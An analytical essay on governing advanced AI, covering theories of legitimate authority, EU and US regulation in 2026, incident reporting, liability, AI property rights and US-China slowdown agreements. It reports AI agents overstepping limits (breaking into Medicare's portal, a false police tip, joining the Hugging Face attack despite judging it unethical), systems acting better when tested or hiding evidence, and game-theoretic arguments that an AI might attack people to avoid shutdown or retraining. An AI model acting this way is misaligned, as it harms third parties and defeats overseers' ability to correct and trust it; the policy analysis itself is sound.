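Even if a system's decisions were excellent, people could ask why they should have to obey them. Four theories of authority give different answers.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must justify their use of power with "public reason", meaning reasons that those citizens can understand and assess. If an AI system freezes a shopkeeper's account because of a pattern across four million variables, she can't dispute that reason the way she could dispute a claim that she received stolen money. Rost concludes that decisions people can't understand fail Rawls's requirement.

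But Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, not to every administrative decision. Citizens could understand and endorse a law that lets AI run the power grid within set limits, even if they couldn't follow each adjustment. This reply is less convincing for the shopkeeper, whose livelihood and rights are at stake.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. A slave whose kind master never interferes still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Citizens would be in a similar position under a benevolent AI system that they couldn't effectively contest. Governments normally reduce domination by giving courts or voters more control over officials, but Rost thinks this can't work when the domination comes from the gap in ability between people and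 the system. Strict limits on what the system can physically do might help, if they held no matter how clever it was.

David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund requires a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, which excludes those of people who are, say, crazy or vicious. He compares democracy to a jury trial. If the trial is fair, its verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because they can all accept that trials tend to get the answer right.

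The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), replying that "because I know best", if accurate, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". A superintelligence would strengthen his case, because people might accept that it knew best about power dispatch, as they accept that computers play better chess. They would still have reason to doubt its goals, which they couldn't infer from its skill. Estlund's objection therefore still applies unless people can also agree on whom the system serves.

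Joseph Raz's account of authority gives a superintelligent system its best chance of counting as legitimate. One of several conditions he sets is that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. *The Service Conception* calls this the normal justification thesis. A driver who wants to reach the hospital quickly has reason to follow a navigation system that knows the traffic, even if she can't reconstruct the route calculation. On this view, a good record is evidence that the condition holds, but it doesn't itself create authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many people found his account implausible and that it relies on very few ideas. A regulator would still have to work out whether people could assess a superintelligent system's record.

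### Judging results instead of reasoning

People can judge many results without following the reasoning that led to them. A freight customer knows whether her parcel arrived. If a system makes a million payments and independent audits find no errors, its error rate is probably below three in a million.

A good record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A system with a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through ten years without one. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore can't show that a system is safe enough to run a country's payments.

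Rost worries that people won't know what would have happened without the system. Randomised trials could sometimes show them. A regulator could assign the system to 20 of 40 similar districts by lot and compare delivery times or power cuts, without understanding how the system works. Such a trial is much harder to run for a decision that affects the whole economy at once, and a system that recognised the trial might behave better than usual.

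Overseers also misjudge a system if they grade it against their own answers. If an inspector is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a system that copied all her answers, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent, while one that was always right would score 80. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI judges similarly overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

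Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. In 2016 mathematicians used a computer to produce a proof of about 200 terabytes. It was too long for anyone to read, but a fairly simple program could check every step. People still have to make sure such a proof answers the question they meant to ask.

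People can often check only part of a business decision. An official can easily confirm that a delivery route reaches 50 addresses and covers 400 kilometres, but may find it very hard to tell whether a shorter route exists. A regulator usually needs only the first kind of check, because a decision has to be acceptable, not the best possible. But showing that a large program has no hidden flaw can be harder than writing the program. AI tools might help people check more, if people could trust them.

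Institutions also already do more than any one citizen can understand, across areas such as tax law, vaccine approval and air traffic control. Rost answers that a diligent reader could in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, because reader and judge have the same kind of mind. In practice, the more important protection may be that human experts outside such an institution can assess every part of its work. A drug company's rivals, for example, have the skill and the motive to find mistakes in its trials. That protection would disappear if no person could assess a system's decisions.

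Rost anticipates the complaint that an AI ruler is bound to fail democratic tests. He replies that the tests aren't rigged, because human institutions get mixed results on them, and central banks largely pass the accountability test. But he doesn't address another circularity. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so a radical gap undermines those checks by definition. He needs to show that superintelligence would create such a gap in a particular area of work, which seems unlikely for parcel delivery and much more likely for managing a whole economy. Rost himself suggests keeping AI authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

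### Other things to want from government

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to identify what people with different politics should all want more of if superintelligence is coming. They group their criteria under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** AI progress is safe but reasonably quick, and countries avoid chaos and catastrophic failures to cooperate.
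- **Allocation:** everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the benefits, and wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated.
- **Population:** people don't mistreat digital minds that can suffer, and nobody can swamp an election by copying digital voters.
- **Process:** those in charge are wise, understand the technology, and can act quickly and adapt old rules.

If a system halved deaths from disease but nobody could follow its reasoning, it would fail Rost's legitimacy test. Bostrom and colleagues would also count the lives saved and ask who benefited, whereas Rost leaves the distribution of benefits aside. The two approaches can also conflict over speed, because hearings and independent reviews take time. As an alternative to faster government, Bostrom and colleagues allow for the ability to slow AI development until ordinary procedures can keep up.

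They are also more willing to rethink democratic principles. People might still value political participation for its own sake even if a superintelligence could learn what they wanted without asking, though whether the superintelligence should then govern is a separate dispute. They worry more about consent, because a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and they suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser. Persuasion would also be a problem for oversight, since legislators might leave a hearing with such a system satisfied whether or not its decisions were sound.

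## Can national law reach an AI system that runs businesses?

Governments can already sue, fine and restrain the companies that make or use AI. An AI system that runs a business largely by itself is harder for the law to reach, because its owner may live abroad and it may have acted without any employee deciding what it should do. The system also has no legal duties of its own, so a court can't convict it or order it to pay.

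### Who can do what in December 2026

The European Commission has wider powers over AI models than any American agency has under an AI law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, test a model directly, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and take the model off the European market. But the Act's preamble suggests that the rules don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal work, as long as no product depends on it and it doesn't affect people's rights. A very dangerous model might be used only in this way for its first months, as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was.

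California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*.

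The federal government relies on voluntary measures. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that a presidential order in June lets developers give agencies access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and that the National Security Agency runs classified tests. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing.

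President Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't limit the group to superhuman systems. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. They are therefore due in mid-February 2027.

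| Law or body | What officials can learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, serious incidents, the model itself | Order repairs, remove the model from the EU market, fine up to 3% of turnover |
| California | Published safety plans, critical incidents | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety plans, incidents within 72 hours | Sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
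| White House Accord | What companies choose to share | Nothing enforceable |
| Super Intelligence Force | What companies choose to report | Recommend measures to the president |

Some of this has changed since October. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December the six companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

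The midterm elections may matter more. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" could get that much support, but strong general rules probably couldn't.

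A regulator has to see what a system does, judge it, intervene and be obeyed. The European Commission has legal tools for all of this, but only for models on the European market. The American states' powers are mostly limited to seeing what systems do, and for that they depend on companies' reports. The federal government showed it can intervene in June, when it got Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline within hours, but it used a one-off order and knew little about the danger. None of these laws makes officials better at judging a system more capable than they are.

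### Eleven days of turnover

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Three per cent of 365 days is 10.95 days, so the maximum is about eleven days of turnover. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine, and G is what it gains from the violation.

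Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion can release a new model early by skipping a required safety test. If the model raises sales by 20 per cent and half of the extra sales is profit, each day saved is worth a tenth of a day's turnover, or about $14 million. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

| Days saved by skipping the test | Gain | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
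|---|---|---|
| 10 | $137 million | 9% |
| 30 | $411 million | 27% |
| 60 | $822 million | 55% |
| 90 | $1.23 billion | 82% |
| 120 | $1.64 billion | Even certainty isn't enough |

The fine is a good deterrent when a company would save only a week or two by releasing early. If it would save more than about 110 days, the company can budget for the fine and release early anyway. State penalties are worth paying to save far less time, because $1 million is ten and a half minutes of this company's turnover.

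Growth weakens the European fine further, because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. If the company's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum is less than four days of current turnover. Appeals also take a long time. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court didn't settle the case until 2024. A developer might replace its models many times in seven years.

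A fine can even make a violation feel more acceptable. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Once parents could pay for the extra time, they seem to have stopped feeling that they owed it to the staff to be punctual.

The Commission can avoid this by combining the fine with an order that keeps the model off the European market for as long as the skipped test would have taken. The company then loses most of what it gained in Europe and still has to pay the fine. This works only while Europe can do without the model. Once hospitals and payment firms depend on it, withdrawing it would cause the same problems as any other shutdown, and the regulator may be left with only the fine.

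### The Medicare breach

Fines also depend on someone noticing the violation, which can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later the company published a list of incidents alongside its new reporting protocol and left this case out. Görgen, a commentator working from press reports, gives no exact dates for the breach or the discovery.

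Even so, the government heard about the breach 72 to 101 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 of those days. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have cut that period to three days, but the total delay would still have been at least five weeks. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident doesn't shorten the time before discovery, and may give the company a reason not to look hard for incidents.

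The Medicare breach might not have counted as a critical safety incident in California anyway. Most of the state's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody probably falls outside it. American agencies published a much broader definition on 16 October. They say a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The agencies also want reports of near-misses. The Medicare breach would almost certainly qualify as a control incident, but the agencies' practices are voluntary.

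Anthropic's incidents show similar delays. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. Another model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. In other cases, companies noticed nothing. According to Görgen, the independent lab Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies.

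A regulator can use such outside discoveries to estimate how much a company is missing. Ecologists have long counted fish in a similar way. Suppose a company reports 30 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which 6 are also on the company's list. The researchers' sample suggests that the company catches about 60 per cent of incidents, which gives a total of

30 × 10 / 6 = 50

The company has therefore probably missed 20 incidents, 16 of which nobody has found yet. The estimate assumes the two searches are independent. If some incidents are hard for everyone to spot, which is likely when a capable system hides evidence of what it did, the true total is higher.

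Companies may also hide what they find. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but in November its members discussed incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters account, links this protection to operators of banks, power systems and other infrastructure, so it is unclear who would get it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting by mid-November.

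American aviation has a reasonable compromise. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but only if the mistake was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty if the report is prompt and raise it sharply if the report comes after an outsider has found the problem.

### Outsiders inside the company

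An embedded evaluator works inside the company and watches development as it happens, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for a report. METR's study of Anthropic came close to this, but METR was there by invitation, couldn't publish much of its best evidence, and had no power to give orders.

The Accord's auditors may be even weaker. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid criticizing the company. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts.

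The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better arrangement, with its own inspectors stationed at every commercial nuclear plant. They don't need the owner's permission to look around, they rotate so they don't get too friendly with the operators, and they work for an agency that can shut the plant down. An AI regulator could copy each of these features.

But examiners who work on site can still miss serious risks. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on complicated credit bets while dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. The bank didn't tell the examiners about the growing risk, and they didn't follow up on the clues they had. Evaluators of a superintelligent system would have a much harder job. They would be most useful for checking facts that they could verify without matching its intelligence, such as whether the company ran a required test, which permissions an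 agent had, or whether managers ignored a warning.

They could also check how much of the research humans still do, which Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. US Representative Lori Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

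The report would have to state how much of the AI's code people review. A company might truthfully report that AI writes 90 per cent of its code without disclosing whether anyone reads it. Suppose a lab's staff can properly review 2,000 changes to its training software each week. If AI starts out making 2,000 changes a week and that number doubles every three months, the share that nobody reviews rises from zero to 50 per cent after three months and 75 per cent after six. A yearly report could miss the whole transition, and even a quarterly one would leave little time to debate what to do.

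The law should therefore set a trigger in advance. For instance, it could require an outside review once people check fewer than half of the changes. Companies might accept this more readily than a limit on capability, because some already claim to keep people involved. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes, has written that Anthropic doesn't think Claude could safely develop one frontier model after another unless people supervised and understood the work. Reports on automation would let outsiders check whether the company acts on that view.

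### When nobody decided

Suppose an AI agent runs a chain of warehouses owned by a holding company in another country, whose only director signs the accounts once a year. The agent learns that rival warehouses' agents match its price increases, and soon they all charge 30 per cent more. Price-fixing normally requires an agreement between competitors, but here no person agreed to anything, and the agents may never have exchanged a message.

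Software much simpler than a superintelligent AI can learn to collude on prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing algorithms that hadn't been programmed to collude learned to keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market, without communicating. If one of them cut its price, the others punished it with a temporary price war.

Clayton holds the developer responsible for what an AI system does. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Since January 2026, a California law has also barred people who develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves in civil cases by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so a court there doesn't have to identify an employee who made the decision.

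This works for compensation, but less well for crimes that require intent, because prosecutors usually have to show what someone in the company knew or wanted. Such a person can be hard to find, as the October guidance illustrates. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance describes an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. By definition, then, nobody ordered the action behind a control incident.

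The responsible company may also have too little money to pay for the damage it causes. If the warehouse business owns $1 million and could cause $100 million of damage, its owner can ignore 99 per cent of the possible loss. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let someone set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it, and leave it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this.

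The simplest remedy is to require an AI-run business to carry insurance before it may trade. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, similarly recommends financial security for possible harm, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight, in *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026).

Courts could also borrow from the law of the sea. When a foreign ship damages a pier, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the repairs, even if the owner never appears. A court could freeze an AI agent's bank accounts and order its cloud provider to stop running it, provided the accounts and computers are within the court's reach. A business that keeps them abroad would be exposed only where it has customers, warehouses or goods, which may give courts enough leverage over a freight business but not a software business.

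### Building obedience to law into the agent

All these remedies take effect after the agent has acted. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when their owners tell them to. They think this matters most in high-stakes settings, above all in government. A dictator needs soldiers and officials who carry out illegal orders, and AI agents that obeyed every command would fill that role.

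They would also have the law impose duties directly on agents, which doesn't require giving the agents rights. A law could forbid an agent to fix prices, and courts could then ask whether the agent did so, without first looking for a guilty employee. The law could enforce the duty indirectly, for example by barring government agencies from using agents that haven't been shown to follow the law.

Earlier proposals of this kind usually required programmers to translate laws into code, which doesn't work for a rule such as "take reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read ordinary legal language and reason about it. But a model that understands a rule may still break it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack joined in although their recorded reasoning showed they considered it unethical. An agent that understood computer crime law perfectly might do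 the same if its training had rewarded high scores more than restraint. Law-following AI is therefore a goal for alignment research and doesn't solve the alignment problem.

If developers did solve it, the agents would still have to decide what to do when the law is unclear. Agents that refused whenever there was any doubt would be useless in business, where lawyers disagree all the time. If they instead acted whenever they could find a plausible legal argument, they would behave like aggressive tax advisers, and a superintelligent agent could probably find such an argument for almost anything. Developers could require agents to ask a person in doubtful cases, but consulting people takes time, which is why firms are tempted to remove them.

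Lawful behaviour can also concentrate power. American antitrust law punishes companies that exclude rivals unfairly, but it generally doesn't punish a company for winning. In 1945, Judge Learned Hand ruled against the aluminium producer Alcoa, but he suggested that the law shouldn't condemn a company that had outlasted its rivals merely through "superior skill, foresight and industry". A superintelligent system would have more of all three than any competitor. It could lawfully take over a country's freight by offering better service at lower prices.

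An AI system that follows the law might also influence that law. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Instead of using stolen names, a law-following system could lawfully find a million people who would benefit from a rule change, write a different persuasive letter for each of them, and ask them to sign. If the legislature changed the rule, the system could legally do what the old rule had forbidden. Legislators could ban AI systems from lobbying, but the owner could still lobby with the system's advice.

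### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving certain advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Their main concern is human safety, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer.

The argument starts with a world in which AI systems have no rights and want different things from people. People can switch a system off or retrain it, and either would defeat the system's goals. The system might therefore try to disable people first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike even sooner. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are illustrative, since the argument depends mainly on their order. People's payoff is listed first and the AI's second.

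| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave it alone, the AI gets a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1 each, although they would have preferred peace, which would have given each of them 3.

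Contract and property rights make trade possible. Suppose trade gives each side 1 extra unit a year for as long as peace lasts, and each side values next year's gain at 90 per cent of this year's. The whole stream is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Peace is now worth 3 + 10 = 13 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is still worth only 4, because a side that destroys its trading partner gets no more trade. Neither side has a reason to attack as long as it expects the other to keep the peace.

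Rights matter because nobody trades much with a partner who can take everything back. A system that earned money for designing a drug would gain nothing if its owner confiscated the money the next day. Salib and Goldstein want the first trades to be small, so that neither side risks much before learning whether the other keeps its promises.

Trade doesn't guarantee peace even in this example. If the AI expects people to attack, it still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting, so mutual attack is also stable. The two sides also have to trust each other, and an AI that has read about people's plans to delete it might not trust them.

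The result also depends on how long the system expects to last. If it expects only a 20 per cent chance of surviving each year, its future trade is worth about 1.22 instead of 10, and peace is worth about 4.22, barely more than an attack. Developers currently replace their models every few months. The argument works well only if the system cares about its successors or has some assurance that it will keep running.

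A much more serious problem is that people may have little to sell to a superintelligence. If trade with people brings it only 0.1 units a year, peace is worth 4 to it, the same as an attack. Economists would answer that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because their time is limited. A superintelligent system might pay people to inspect bridges if it had more valuable uses for its chips. But the gain also has to cover the cost of keeping the trading partner alive. America had over 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because a tractor did the same work for less than the price of feed. People are better placed than horses because they own land, mines and power stations, which the AI could buy but could also take.

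Chesterman opposes making AI systems legal persons at present. Supporters often compare them to corporations, but he replies that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car would own nothing. Salib and Goldstein's AI systems would own assets, so a victim could at least sue for those. But developers could still use the systems to shield themselves from liability by giving each one just enough money to seem adequately funded.

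Property rights might also speed up the loss of human control, because AI systems could use them to acquire much of a country's wealth through honest trade. Suppose AI systems own 0.1 per cent of a country's wealth and earn 20 per cent a year, all of which they reinvest, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The AI systems would own half of the country's wealth after about 45 years, or after about 18 years if they earned 50 per cent a year.

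Those rights would also make the systems harder to stop. A government that shuts down a company's system has to deal with the company's lawyers. If the system owned its chips and had contracts with thousands of firms, it could sue for compensation itself, and its trading partners would probably support it. A legislature could try to prevent this by limiting how much an AI system may own, or by making its rights expire unless lawmakers renew them. It would have to do so at the start, because once AI systems held a large part of the country's wealth, taking it away would give them a strong reason to attack.

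## Could governments hold the controls together?

A country that regulates AI on its own may lose business to other countries and still be exposed to the danger. If Canada required a human check on every large automated payment, a payment company could serve Canadians from a data centre in a country without that rule. Canada could block the foreign service, but once Canadian shops and banks relied on it, blocking it would be as disruptive as any other shutdown.

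Computing work already moves across borders like this. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have used American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that since November exporters have needed a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US. A Chinese company that loses access there can look for a country the rule doesn't cover.

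Military rivalry gives governments another reason not to act alone. The last country to slow down can pull ahead, and recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

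### What inspectors change

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between people and AI systems without rights, so both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1. A promise to slow down doesn't help if either side can break it in secret.

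Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other side to start racing too. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, which on average is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

This is less than 3, the payoff from keeping the agreement, if q is above 50 per cent. If a country that is caught also loses its computers and gets 0, the inspectors need to succeed only 40 per cent of the time. With the original penalty and q = 80 per cent, the game becomes:

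| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **A cheats** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it, but still does best by cheating if the other cheats. Each must therefore also believe that the other wants the agreement to last.

Whether an agreement to slow down holds depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think the race is. If they believed that a country racing alone had a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and valued that outcome at −10 and success at 5, racing while the other side slows would be worth only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5. Neither side would want to break the agreement, even without inspectors.

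Inspections can make an arms control agreement worth signing, but they don't guarantee that it will last. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972, secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for many years afterwards. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. That treaty ended in 2019, after the US accused Russia of violating it.

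### Plan A

The most detailed design for an AI agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that China's leaders fear unemployment, rogue AI, and what America might do if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander adds in *Introducing Plan A*, his account of the plan, that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind.

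The first year relies on counting chips. Companies declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops, but companies may keep running existing models, with devices installed to confirm that they aren't training new ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute.

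Plan A measures compute in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and its figures imply a world total of about 280 million units at that point. The one per cent that a country could hide would therefore be 2.8 million units, 28 times as many chips as xAI's Colossus had when it opened in 2024 as one of the largest AI data centres. The argument is that even a project of this size would fall far behind the open ones. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of compute would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

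From 2030, development resumes under four principles:

- **Slower research.** Governments forbid rapid recursive self-improvement. The US and China raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate, and stop for several years when AI matches the best human experts.
- **Published research.** Companies disclose "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put it in Axios' *First look*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Rivals and auditors could then spot a dangerous method or a model secretly trained to serve its owner, while customers' conversations stay private.
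- **Several comparable developers.** With methods public and progress limited, dozens of companies in many countries catch up. A country could then replace a supplier that misbehaved.
- **Reversible progress.** Developers improve AI mainly by adding computers, because people can switch off a data centre but can't make everyone forget an algorithm.

The fourth principle creates a problem of its own. World compute reaches 60 billion H100 units by 2034, over 200 times the 2029 amount. If the deal failed then, the race would restart with all that compute. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, credits the researcher Tom Davidson with this objection, which he calls the "dry tinder" problem. The paper suggests limiting compute more and algorithms less.

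Plan A proposes putting new data centres where the rival can reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese computers, and China would destroy the computers first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. A country that broke the deal would lose most of the computers it needed to win the race, ideally without anyone being killed.

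The authors recommend these policies and predict their effects, including economic growth of about 50 per cent in 2032, but they don't predict that governments will adopt them. Hamamoto reports that five of the six authors put the chance of adoption at 3 to 15 per cent and the chance of a near-maximum-speed race at 25 to 50 per cent. One of the five, Eli Lifland, gives Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 per cent for the race. He is confident that Plan A is better but "very much not confident" in the precise figures. No data could confirm these estimates, so they are best read as the opinions of well-informed people who designed the plan.

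The scenario also leaves out the hardest political question, because it is designed so that America makes only good decisions while other countries follow their interests. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. In the game above, an American president who expected to win the race might value it at 4 instead of 1, and would then reject an agreement worth 3 no matter how good the inspectors were.

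### A stricter agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the development of more capable general AI, for decades if necessary. Their draft agreement also starts with the US and China but differs from Plan A in important ways.

| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Stops in 2029, then resumes under a rising limit | None above 10²⁴ operations, and only with approval above 10²² |
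| Research | Companies publish almost all of it | States forbid work that leads toward superintelligence |
| Chips | Companies declare them, and governments audit them | Only monitored sites may hold more than 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| When superintelligence may come | Around 2040 in the scenario | When scientists have a long record of solving alignment problems |

The operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. The upper limit would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

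The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds well. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could exceed the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to exceed the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after about four years and two months, which could put it below the level at which approval is required. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

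That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect governments to be able to enforce the limits by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an idea leaves much less evidence than a data centre, and interviews would reveal little once AI systems did most of the research.

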